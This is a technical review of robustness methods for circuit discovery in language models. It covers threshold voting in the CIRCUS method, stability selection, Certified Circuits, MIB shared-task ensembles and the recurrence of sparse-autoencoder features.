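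The eight-edge example works because each view lacks something that another contains. But if one threshold setting is stricter than another in every respect, its view may be just a subset of the other setting's view.

Suppose the views form a chain,

$$E^{(1)}\subseteq E^{(2)}\subseteq\dots\subseteq E^{(B)},$$

with $E^{(1)}$ the tightest. The strict core is the intersection of all the views. Every edge in $E^{(1)}$ is also in the other views, so it belongs to the core. An edge outside $E^{(1)}$ is missing from at least one view, so it does not. Therefore $C_1=E^{(1)}$, and the analyst could have obtained the core by running the tightest configuration alone.

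This proof requires only that one view lie inside all the others. The rest can differ in any other way without changing the strict core. Conversely, if the strict core equals one of the views, that view must lie inside all the others.

When the views form a chain, with each view containing the one before it, the vote returns one of the original circuits at any cut-off. An edge that first appears in view $j$ also appears in every later view, so its score is $(B-j+1)/B$. With three views, the possible scores are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and the corresponding cores are the tightest, middle and loosest views.

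Parekh demonstrates the problem with three pairs of thresholds, with the node threshold first: (0.6, 0.95), (0.8, 0.98) and (0.9, 0.99). Hanna and colleagues list the middle pair as the default for circuit-tracer. The strict core equalled a single view on all 50 Gemma prompts and all 20 Llama prompts.

Parekh writes that the core was "trivially equal to the loosest configuration", but it should be the tightest, as Parekh's own formal statement requires. Lower thresholds prune more, so (0.6, 0.95) is the tightest pair. An earlier version of the paper also calls this pair the loosest, but reports results that confirm it is the tightest. Dropping it raised the core for one prompt from 625 edges to 6,917, while dropping either of the others changed nothing. Removing the loosest configuration from a nested chain could not have enlarged the core.

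The reported numbers for that prompt fit three nested views of the following sizes:

| Node and edge thresholds | Edges in the view | Score of the edges that first appear here |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.95 | 625 | 1 |
| 0.8, 0.98 | 6,917 | 2/3 |
| 0.9, 0.99 | 25,478 | 1/3 |

The union is about 41 times larger than the core, which matches the paper's headline claim that consensus circuits are about 40 times smaller than the union. In this run, however, the ratio only compares the strictest threshold setting with the most lenient one, so an analyst could make it as large as they like by moving the two settings further apart.

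In the earlier version, Parekh also reported a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.13 between the three views and took such low overlap as a sign that the consensus was informative. But differences in size alone can produce values this low. The largest view here contains all of the smallest, yet their overlap is only 625/25,478, or 0.025. Measuring containment instead would reveal this nesting. The crossed configurations that Parekh later adopted had higher mean overlaps, 0.33 on Gemma and 0.35 on Llama.

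Nesting also brings back the problem the vote was supposed to solve. With a slightly different triple, (0.65, 0.94), (0.82, 0.97) and (0.92, 0.995), the core for the same prompt had 887 edges instead of 625. Both thresholds rise together in this triple too, so its views are probably nested. If they are, the 42% increase comes entirely from the change in the tightest pair, and the other two pairs have no effect.

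### Crossing the node and edge thresholds

Parekh's remedy is to move the two thresholds in opposite directions, as in the pairs (0.6, 0.99) and (0.9, 0.95). An edge in both views must connect two of the most influential nodes and also rank high enough in a larger graph, where it competes with many more edges. Neither view alone imposes both requirements.

Crossing the thresholds does not guarantee that the views will differ in the right way, so Parekh counted the prompts on which the strict core still equalled one of the views:

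| Model | Thresholds | Number of views | Prompts where the core equals one view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | nested | 3 | 50 of 50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | crossed | 5 | 3 of 50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | crossed | 9 | 8 of 50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | nested | 3 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | crossed | 5 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | crossed | 9 | 0 of 20 |

Crossing the two thresholds solves most of the problem. Parekh attributes part of the improvement to using more configurations, but the Gemma results do not support this, since nine crossed views gave more matches than five. This may be because a longer list of threshold pairs is more likely to include one that is fairly strict on both thresholds, whose view then lies inside the others. The paper names only two of the crossed pairs, so readers cannot check this explanation from the text.

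The match count is also an easy test to pass. If a core has 600 edges and the tightest view has those same 600 plus one more, the two sets differ, so the prompt counts as one where the vote produced a new circuit. Measuring the overlap between the core and the most similar view would be more informative, because it would show whether the vote typically removes a few edges from an existing view or produces a substantially different circuit.

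A core that matches none of the views might still match the view from a threshold pair that the analyst did not include. For example, the pair (0.6, 0.95) combines the strict thresholds of the two crossed pairs above. Its view lies inside the (0.6, 0.99) view and may also lie inside the (0.9, 0.95) view. If it lies inside both, the crossed core contains the whole (0.6, 0.95) view and possibly more. The number of additions determines how much the analyst gained by voting instead of choosing (0.6, 0.95) directly, and match counts do not measure it.

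The core still depends partly on the strictest setting. An edge can enter a view only if both of its nodes survive node pruning, and lowering the node threshold can remove nodes but never add them. A strict core built from crossed pairs can therefore contain only nodes that survive the lowest node threshold on the list. If that threshold is 0.6, a node that survives only at 0.65 or above cannot appear, no matter how many lenient configurations the analyst adds.

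### What happens on a full grid

Parekh also uses a $5\times5$ grid of thresholds, which gives 25 views and a much finer range of stability scores. The full grid includes many crossed pairs, as well as the corner where both thresholds are strictest. The strict core lies inside every view, including this corner view. If loosening either threshold could only add edges, the corner view would lie inside the other 24 views, and the strict core would equal it. The crossed pairs would then not affect the strict core, although they would still affect the scores of other edges.

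Depending on the pruning algorithm, loosening a threshold may remove some edges as well as add others. The published pseudocode that circuit-tracer follows prunes nodes before edges, so this needs to be checked separately for the node threshold and the edge threshold.

Once the algorithm has fixed the nodes, raising the edge threshold adds edges and never removes any. Each edge's score does not depend on the edge threshold, so a higher threshold only takes the algorithm further down the same ranked list.

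Raising the node threshold can remove edges, even though it can only add nodes. The new nodes bring new edges, so the algorithm divides each node's incoming influence among more sources, and an edge that ranked high in the smaller graph can fall below the cut-off in the larger one.

A small graph shows how. A logit receives 60% of its input from a feature and 40% from token B. The feature receives 60% of its own input from token A and 40% from an error node. A strict node threshold drops the error node and a lenient one keeps it. Without the error node, token A supplies all of the feature's remaining input, which raises the score of the edge between them:

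| Edge | Score without the error node | Score with the error node |
|---|---|---|
| Feature to logit | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Token A to feature | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Token B to logit | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Error node to feature | – | 0.24 |

The scores in each column add up to 1.6, so an edge threshold of 0.6 requires a combined score of at least 0.96. Without the error node, the algorithm reaches this by keeping the edges from the feature to the logit and from token A to the feature. With the error node, it keeps the edges to the logit from the feature and token B. Loosening the node threshold has therefore removed the edge from token A to the feature, even though both nodes are still in the graph.

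The strict core of a full grid can therefore be smaller than its corner view, because the vote removes corner edges that lose their rank when more nodes enter the graph. Such cases may be uncommon, since real graphs have thousands of edges and Parekh's edge thresholds are far above 0.6. The nested triple doesn't show how common they are in a grid, because its edge threshold rises along with the node threshold, which leaves more room for an edge whose score has dropped. Some views in a grid loosen only the node threshold. Comparing the strict core with the corner view for each prompt would measure this directly, and takes a fraction of a second.

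The bootstrap results for the grid are consistent with one view determining the core, but they do not prove it. On one graph, the strict core across all 25 views had 180 edges. Parekh drew 25 configurations at random from the grid with replacement, 100 times, and found a 95% interval of 180 to 265 edges for the size of the core. The interval cannot extend below 180 because each resample uses some or all of the same views, and an intersection of fewer views can only stay the same or grow.

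Each resample has a 36% chance, $(24/25)^{25}$, of leaving out any given configuration. If the corner view alone determined the core, about 64 of the 100 resamples would give exactly 180 edges and the rest would give more. The core grows by up to 47% when some configurations are missing, so it is only moderately stable, although Parekh interprets the interval as evidence that it is robust to which configurations are sampled. The interval also provides no information about thresholds outside the grid.

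### Changes between versions of the method

The meaning of the tiers has changed between versions of the paper, with large consequences for the same data. In the earlier version, an edge's tier depended on both its stability and its influence. Contingent edges had medium stability and high influence, while noise edges were low on both. The current version uses stability alone. For the prompt with 25,478 edges in the union, the two definitions compare as follows:

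| Views containing the edge | Number of edges | Earlier version | Current definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 625 | core | core |
| 2 of 3 | 6,292 | 3,717 contingent | contingent |
| 1 of 3 | 18,561 | 2,497 contingent | noise |

The earlier version labelled no edges as noise and left 18,639 without a label. Under the current definition, about 73% of the union is noise, including 2,497 edges that Parekh previously described as influential alternative routes. The current version's summary table still lists 6.2 thousand contingent edges, the total under the old definition, although two-fifths of them would now count as noise.

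In three nested views, only the most lenient threshold kept an edge with a score of 1/3. The edge may be weak, but its absence from the other two views is not random, so "noise" is a misleading name for this tier. The earlier practice of checking an edge's influence before rejecting it was more cautious.

Parekh's blog post about the method, *The Parliament in the Model*, describes running circuit discovery many times while varying the attribution method, the set of examples and the importance threshold. In the paper, only the pruning threshold varies, and all views come from one graph. The post also defines strict consensus as a stability above 50%, while the paper's strict core requires a score of 1.

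In the eight-edge example, the blog's cut-off gives {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} and the paper's gives {*a*}. On the $5\times5$ grid, a cut-off of 50% gave 1,588 edges, nearly nine times as many as the strict core. The blog post repeats the claim that strict cores are about 40 times smaller than the union, but on the prompt with 625 core edges, this is true only at a cut-off of 1. At 50%, the core would have 6,917 edges and be less than four times smaller. The paper's experiments match its own definition, so that definition is the right one for interpreting the results. A vote that also varied methods and examples would be a broader test, but the paper's results cannot show how it would turn out.

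### What a stability score measures

An edge's stability score is how often it survives within the chosen set of configurations, which Parekh calls a conditional frequency. A score of 0.75 therefore does not mean that the edge has a 75% chance of being part of the model's real mechanism. Parekh compares the score to a posterior inclusion probability, which in Bayesian statistics is the probability, given the data and some prior assumptions, that a variable belongs in a model, but acknowledges that CIRCUS has no probabilistic model behind it. In the eight-edge example, copying one view raised *b* from 0.75 to 0.8 and lowered *d* to 0.6 without changing the network, so neither number can be the probability of a fact about the network.

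The score also depends closely on the influence values used to produce the views. With the node threshold fixed, an edge with higher influence survives every edge threshold that a weaker one survives, so it scores at least as high. Parekh found that edges present in all 25 views of a grid had about 70 times the mean influence of edges present in only one. A procedure that selects edges by influence would be expected to produce this gap, so the gap is not independent evidence that stable edges matter more in the model. Parekh therefore tested the cores separately with activation patching.

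One of the paper's checks on the stability score could not have failed. Parekh leaves out each of three configurations in turn and compares an edge's score with how often it appears in the configuration left out. The points fall exactly on the diagonal, which Parekh presents as a sign that the score is consistent. But each configuration is left out once, so an edge that appears in two of the three will always appear in two of the three left out, whatever the graph looks like. A more demanding test would calculate the score from some configurations and use it to predict which edges survive under others.

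CIRCUS's voting rule comes from stability selection, a statistical method that repeats an analysis on random subsamples of the data and bounds the expected number of false selections. Parekh notes that this bound does not apply to CIRCUS, because the analyst chooses a fixed list of thresholds instead of drawing random samples.

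## Voting over data samples and discovery methods

A vote across pruning thresholds tests edges within a single graph. To claim that an edge would also turn up with other prompts, or under another way of scoring edges, the analyst has to vary the prompts or the scoring method. Each choice supports a different claim:

| What varies between views | What a high stability score supports | What it cannot reveal |
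|---|---|---|
| Pruning threshold | The edge has enough influence to survive strict pruning | Errors in the edge weights |
| Random sample of prompts | The method would select the edge again on similar prompts | Errors the method makes on every sample |
| Discovery method | The edge does not depend on one method's approximation | Errors that all the methods share |

Voting over random samples has the most developed theory, which comes from the statistics of choosing variables for a regression.

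### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's *Stability Selection* (2008) is about finding the few variables that matter among thousands of candidates. One of its datasets records the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium, along with the rate at which each sample produces vitamin B2. Meinshausen and Bühlmann shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that the shuffled genes could not help predict that rate. They then ran the Lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, with a penalty that controls how many remain nonzero. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the usual approach, the Lasso still selected 14 shuffled genes.

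Stability selection runs the same method about 100 times, each time on a random half of the samples drawn without replacement. It keeps the variables selected in at least a fraction $\pi$ of the runs. In the gene example, four of the six intact genes stood out from the shuffled ones. All six did when Meinshausen and Bühlmann also randomly varied the penalty on each gene.

The method's main attraction is a bound on the expected number of false selections, $V$:

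$$\mathbb{E}[V]\le\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p},$$

where $p$ is the number of candidates, $q$ is the average number selected per run, and $\pi$ is above 0.5. Suppose a discovery method chooses among 10,000 edges and selects 200 on each half of the prompts. With a cut-off of 0.9, the expected number of false edges in the core is at most $200^2/(0.8\times10{,}000)=5$.

The bound follows from the same numbers. Each run selects 2% of the edges, so a noise edge has at most a 2% chance of selection if the method does not favour noise. If we split the prompts into two disjoint halves, the halves are independent, so the chance that both runs select the edge is at most 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. An edge that appears in at least 90% of all runs must appear in both halves of at least 80% of such splits, because each half misses it at most 10% of the time. Since a noise edge's rate of double selection averages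 at most 0.0004 across datasets, it can reach 0.8 in at most 0.0004/0.8 = 0.05% of them. For 10,000 edges, this gives a bound of five.

Raising the cut-off has less effect on the bound than selecting fewer edges per run:

| Edges selected per run | Cut-off 0.6 | Cut-off 0.9 | Cut-off 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 200 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| 400 | 80 | 20 | 16 |

Moving from a cut-off of 0.9 to a strict core lowers the bound only from 5 to 4, and a single unlucky sample can then exclude a real edge. Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend cut-offs between 0.6 and 0.9 and report that results vary little within that range. Strict consensus has a precedent in Bolasso, a 2008 method that keeps only the variables the Lasso selects in every resample. It finds the right variables as the data grow, if the number of candidates stays fixed and the penalty shrinks at a suitable rate.

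#### Whether the assumptions hold for circuits

The bound assumes that the data are independent draws from one distribution, that the base method does no worse than random guessing, and that the noise variables are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probabilities of selection. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that exchangeability is a stronger assumption than they would like, but the bound held up well in their tests on real data.

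Prompts generated at random from a template can satisfy the first assumption. Exchangeability is much less plausible because some edges' scores fluctuate more than others', and an unimportant edge with a noisy score will enter more circuits than one with a steady score near zero. It is also unclear which edges count as noise. A regression variable is noise if its true coefficient is zero, but nearly every edge in a trained network has some effect on the output.

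*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) avoids both difficulties by drawing the half-samples in non-overlapping pairs and counting rarely selected variables instead of false ones. In the example above, the core would contain on average at most five edges that the method selects in 2% of half-samples or fewer. This bound requires neither exchangeability nor a definition of noise. But it describes only the method's behaviour, so it doesn't limit the number of edges that the method overrates on every sample. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) stresses that the procedure depends on the quality of the base method's rankings. It also deals with correlated variables, which can split the vote.

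### Why a grid of thresholds has no such bound

The bound holds only if the two chances it multiplies are independent, and views pruned from the same graph are not. Suppose each of 10,000 noise edges has a 2% chance of getting a spurious weight large enough to survive every threshold on the grid. Every view then keeps the same false edges. The expected number in the strict core is 200, while the formula gives 4 for a cut-off of 1. Adding more thresholds of similar strictness will not reduce the 200.

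Meinshausen and Bühlmann also allow several penalty strengths, which play the same role as pruning thresholds, but their votes come from the half-samples. At each strength, they calculate how often each variable is selected across the half-samples, and they keep a variable if this frequency reaches the cut-off at any strength. To preserve the bound, $q$ must then count every variable that a run selects at any strength, so a wider range of strengths weakens the bound. By contrast, in a strict vote across thresholds, an edge must survive at all of them.

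An analyst with many prompts can combine the two by resampling the prompts and applying the same thresholds to each half. This isn't possible with an attribution graph for a single prompt, because there is no set of prompts to resample.

### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use a vote over random samples to obtain a different kind of guarantee. Instead of bounding the average number of errors, they guarantee that a decision about a component will survive any small set of changes to the dataset. Their procedure works with any discovery method that takes a dataset and returns a set of components, which can be neurons or edges:

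1. Delete each example from the dataset independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, and run the discovery method on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
3. Certify a component as "in" if its probability of inclusion is above a cut-off $\tau$, and as "out" if its probability of exclusion is above $\tau$. Abstain on all others.
4. Build the circuit from the components certified as "in".

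The third step uses a statistical test because 1,000 runs give only estimates of the probabilities. The test corrects for the number of components, so there is 99.9% confidence that all the certified decisions are correct. At a cut-off of 0.95, the test abstains on a component that appears in 60% of the runs and certifies one that appears in 1% as "out".

#### The theorem

The guarantee covers up to $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

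$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor .$$

For image models, Anani and colleagues mainly use a cut-off of $\tau=0.95$ and a deletion probability of $p_{\text{del}}=0.6$. Replacing one photograph changes nothing in the 60% of runs that delete it anyway. At worst, the other 40% all switch from including a component to excluding it, so a component included more than 95% of the time would still be included more than 55% of the time, which is a majority. With two replacements, only 36% of runs are sure to be unaffected and the guaranteed rate falls to 31%, so the radius is 1. Deleting 99% of the examples with the same cut-off gives a radius of 59.

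This argument guarantees a majority, but a component needs an inclusion rate of 95% to be certified again. A component at 95.1% could fall to 94% after a single edit, and the procedure would then abstain. According to the theorem as stated, the certified decision stays the same, and according to the paper's introduction, the whole certified circuit does. The appendix proves only that the majority decision cannot flip, so an edit could still remove components from the certified circuit or add new ones.

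(The theorem in the February 2026 preprint covers "fewer than" $r$ edits, which for a radius of 1 would mean none at all. The proof covers up to and including $r$.)

A certificate also doesn't show that a component has any causal role. A discovery method that ignored the data and always returned the same ten neurons would get all ten certified, at any radius the settings allow. Other work provides guarantees about the circuit's behaviour. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) calculates confidence intervals for how well a causal claim holds up under interventions, and applies them to IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. The algorithms in *Provable Guarantees for Automated Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* find circuits that provably agree with the model across a continuous region of inputs.

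#### Accuracy and size

The headline results differ between versions. The February preprint covers image models and claims up to 91% higher accuracy with 45% fewer neurons. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July adds GPT-2 small, and its abstract claims up to 56% higher accuracy and up to 80% fewer components.

Those two maxima come from separate experiments. The table below shows some results from the ICML version, where the baseline is the same discovery method run once on the full dataset. The image model is ResNet-101, a standard classifier, and its components are channels. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. For GPT-2 small, the components are edges scored by EAP-IG, and "shifted" prompts contain added distractions.

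| Test | Full model's accuracy | Baseline accuracy | Certified accuracy | Baseline size | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 33.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34.2% |
| IOI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 12.9% |
| IOI-Hard, shifted | 79% | 85% | 91% | 30% | 29.7% |
| Greater-than, shifted | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 0.8% |

The 56% relative improvement was on ImageNet-A, where the circuit was only 15% smaller, while the 80% reduction in edges was on the greater-than task, where accuracy was already perfect.

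The image results are hard to interpret as evidence about mechanisms. On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits are right 94% of the time, while the full model is right only 7% of the time. A circuit that explained how the model works would reproduce its mistakes. Anani and colleagues find a separate circuit for each class, set everything outside it to zero, and test it only on images of that class, so a "digital watch" circuit that answered "digital watch" to every picture would score 100%. Each result is also the best across all circuit sizes, and the ImageNet test uses the same photographs as the discovery step.

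The language results avoid the first problem, because the model has to choose between two names or dates in each prompt. But some of the certificates use extreme deletion rates. For IOI-Hard and greater-than, Anani and colleagues delete each of the 100 training prompts with 99% probability, so a run keeps one prompt on average and 37% of runs keep none. If an empty run returned an empty circuit, no edge could appear in more than about 63% of runs, which is below every cut-off they used. The certified radii of 42 to 59 on these tasks must therefore depend on how the code handles empty runs. For IOI, they delete each prompt with 95% probability, which leaves five on average and gives a radius of 8 or 9.

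A comparison with simple majority voting is more informative. Anani and colleagues used the same 1,000 runs to build circuits from every neuron that appeared in more than half of them. On the image tests, these circuits were more accurate than the baseline but much less accurate than the certified circuits, so the certified circuits' higher cut-off improved accuracy beyond what averaging alone achieved. But the advantage varies with the architecture. On ViT-B/16, an image transformer, certified and baseline circuits differed by at most about two percentage points in peak accuracy.

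Voting over data also takes little extra compute if the discovery method averages a score over examples, because the analyst can calculate each example's scores once and reuse them in every sample. For one image class, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds in total, compared with 1 second for a single run.

### Filtering edges by the sign of their scores

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests more directly whether unstable edges are worth removing, because it measures how circuits behave relative to the full model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which teams submitted circuits for the same models and tasks. The organisers measured the faithfulness of each team's circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, and summarised the curve in two ways.

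The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well the circuit performs. It is the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how closely the circuit imitates the model. It is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. The two metrics can conflict because leaving out edges that work against the right answer can push faithfulness to 2 or more, which improves CPR and worsens CMD.

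Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, noticed that some edges had a positive EAP-IG score on one sample of prompts and a negative score on another. Across ten samples, this happened to 9.1% of edges for GPT-2 small on IOI and 6.5% for the small model Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. They resampled the training prompts ten times with replacement and kept an edge only if the interval

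$$\mu_e\pm1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{10}}$$

lay entirely on one side of a threshold, where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's ten scores.

This filter is more lenient than it appears. The standard deviation of the bootstrap scores already estimates the uncertainty from having a limited set of prompts. Dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the interval about three times too narrow to reflect that uncertainty, and adding resamples would shrink it further, even with no new data. For example, an edge with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an interval from 0.19 to 0.81, which excludes zero, although roughly one resample in six would give the edge a negative score.

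Even this mild filter had a clear effect on the validation data:

| Model and task | CPR, no filter | CPR, filtered | CMD, no filter | CMD, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
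| Gemma-2, school science | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

Filtering improved CPR in all six cases but worsened CMD in four, including by a factor of 11 for Qwen-2.5 on IOI. The filtered circuits performed the task better, but most matched the model less closely, possibly because many edges with small, uncertain effects matter in combination, even though the sign of each edge's effect is unreliable.

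Nikankin and colleagues accordingly used the filter only in their entry for CPR. They combined it with an exact optimisation that selects the connected set of edges with the highest total score. On the public test set, the combination beat the baseline in four of the six cases. The largest gain was on Qwen-2.5 and IOI, from 2.27 to 2.51. For CMD, they replaced the filter with a minimum quota of positive edges. Arad and colleagues suggest that removing inconsistent components may have made the team's circuits behave more like the whole model, but the validation results suggest the opposite for most tasks.

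### Combining scores from several methods

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in their *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper, combined scores from EAP, EAP-IG, and a version of EAP-IG that interpolates between activations instead of inputs. For each edge, they tried the mean of the three scores, a weighted mean, the maximum and the minimum.

Taking the minimum is equivalent to strict consensus at a fixed score cut-off $c$, since the lowest score is at least $c$ only if all the scores are:

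$$\{e:\min_m S_m(e)\ge c\}=\bigcap_m\{e:S_m(e)\ge c\},$$

where $S_m(e)$ is the score that method $m$ gives to edge $e$. The maximum gives the union in the same way. The mean lets a high score from one method make up for a low score from another. An edge with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 beats one with three scores of 0.5 under the mean (0.6 to 0.5) but loses under the minimum (0.1 to 0.5).

The equivalence fails in two situations. First, if the analyst keeps the top $k$ edges instead of using a fixed cut-off, the minimum always returns $k$ edges, while the intersection of three top-$k$ lists can be much smaller. Second, scores can be negative. An edge with scores of −0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 has a minimum of −0.9, so ranking by absolute value, as the benchmark usually does for CMD, would put it near the top even though the scores disagree.

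Mondorf and colleagues report that the mean worked best, but they give no scores for the minimum or maximum, so the size of the mean's advantage over strict consensus is unknown. The minimum might do badly because EAP gives low scores to some important edges that EAP-IG can recover, and one low score is enough to exclude an edge.

Even the mean had mixed results on the private test set, which the teams could not see:

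| Method | CPR, GPT-2 small, IOI | CPR, Qwen-2.5, IOI | CPR, Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG alone | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Mean of the three EAP methods | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Edge pruning, starting from EAP-IG | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Mean of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

Averaging the three EAP methods helped on IOI but hurt on multiple choice, leaving the average CPR unchanged. The average improved after the team added edge pruning, a slower method that learns through training which edges to keep. Edge pruning considers many edges at once, whereas the EAP methods estimate the effect of changing each edge alone. This fits the idea that voting across methods helps most when their errors differ, though edge pruning was also the strongest single method on average.

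These scores do not directly measure whether an ensemble identifies the right edges. In the results Arad and colleagues compiled, exact patching of every edge had a CPR of 1.21 for Qwen-2.5 on IOI, compared with 1.63 for EAP-IG. Exact patching measures the true individual effect of each edge, yet the edges with the largest individual effects did not form the best circuit. A consensus rule can therefore score poorly on this benchmark even if it estimates the effects of individual edges well.

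### Keeping the scores continuous

Averaging scores preserves information that a vote discards, and an analyst can go further by not selecting edges at all. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025), a "soft circuit" assigns every edge a real number, the average change in the model's loss when that edge is ablated:

$$c(e)=\mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x),y)-L(M(x),y)\big],$$

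where $M$ is the model, $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model without edge $e$, and $L$ compares the output with the right answer $y$. Two edges with almost equal scores can swap ranks without either one entering or leaving the circuit.

Sun compares soft circuits by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two circuits rank all edges identically and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated. In the main experiment, Sun split addition problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and calculated a soft circuit in Gemma-2-2B for each. Linking subtasks whose circuits correlated at 0.6 or more produced roughly five families. Problems with a longer first number and problems with a longer second number fell into different families, and the model's accuracy also changed with the order of the operands, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points.

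This analysis is useful for studying whether a model uses similar computations on different inputs. It still needs a cut-off, but for the similarity between circuits instead of for edges. With a cut-off of 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed one family, while with a cut-off near 1, each subtask formed its own family.

Rank correlation over all edges is also a poor measure of agreement about the important ones. Sun's graph has about 79,000 edges. Exchanging the top 200 with 200 from the middle of the ranking would leave a correlation above 0.99 between the old and new rankings, although a circuit made of the top 200 edges would have changed completely. A correlation of 0.6 therefore mostly reflects the ranking of thousands of edges that no one would include in a circuit. Checking whether the main edges recur would require a measure that gives more weight to high scores.

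Soft circuits also have far too many edges to interpret. To show which components two related subtasks share, Sun took the top 200 from each soft circuit, which brings back the selection step. Scoring first and selecting afterwards still has an advantage over voting on finished circuits, because the analyst can report each edge's average score and its spread across samples. Readers can then see whether an excluded edge scored near zero or narrowly missed the cut-off.

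## Features and components that recur across dictionaries, prompts and models

Learned features have no labels that carry over from one trained dictionary to another, so an analyst must decide which features are the same before counting how many dictionaries each one appears in. Edges between attention heads in GPT-2 small don't need this matching, because each edge stays the same whatever the prompts, method or thresholds.

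Most of the evidence on this comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE has the same form as a transcoder, but it reconstructs the activation it receives instead of predicting an MLP block's output. Its features make up a dictionary. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that reordering an SAE's features doesn't change its output. Two SAEs could therefore learn identical features but list them in completely different orders.

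### Matching features

The usual solution is to compare decoder vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The analyst calculates it for every pair of features, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total. A pair counts as the same feature if its similarity reaches a cut-off. Suppose two dictionaries of three features have these similarities:

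| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The best assignment pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.07. At a cut-off of 0.7, two of the three features recur, while at 0.75 only A1 does. If the analyst instead matched each feature to its nearest neighbour, A1 and A2 would both be matched to B1, and two features would recur even at 0.75.

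Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They count a feature as shared only if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average similarity to the nearest neighbour, the share of features above 0.7, and a strict count like Paulo and Belrose's. These measures give different recurrence figures for the same pair of dictionaries, so the matching rule is another setting an analyst could vary.

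With more than two dictionaries, matches can also be inconsistent. A cosine cutoff of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46°, so feature A can match B and B can match C while A and C are perpendicular. The set of features that recur in every dictionary then depends on which dictionary the analyst starts from. Paulo and Belrose deal with this by averaging over all starting points.

### Recurrence across training runs

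Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on one MLP block of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random starting weights. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with 131,000 features each shared 30%.

They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia block. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no match in any of the other eight, giving them a stability score of 1/9. This share fell slowly as they added dictionaries, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data significantly better than one that falls towards zero.

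Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that better consistency is achievable and that researchers should routinely report it. They avoid a cut-off by averaging the similarity of all matched pairs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|\langle a_i,b_j\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_j\|},$$

where $M$ ranges over the one-to-one assignments between two dictionaries of $n$ features, with decoder vectors $a_i$ and $b_j$. TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest feature activations for each input, scored about 0.80 on Pythia-160M.

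An average of 0.80 is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because it can include many pairs that would fail a cut-off of 0.7 on both encoder and decoder vectors. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary and selected the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Their counts of matched pairs imply that 83% of features would recur at a cut-off of 0.58 on decoder vectors alone, and 92% at 0.34.

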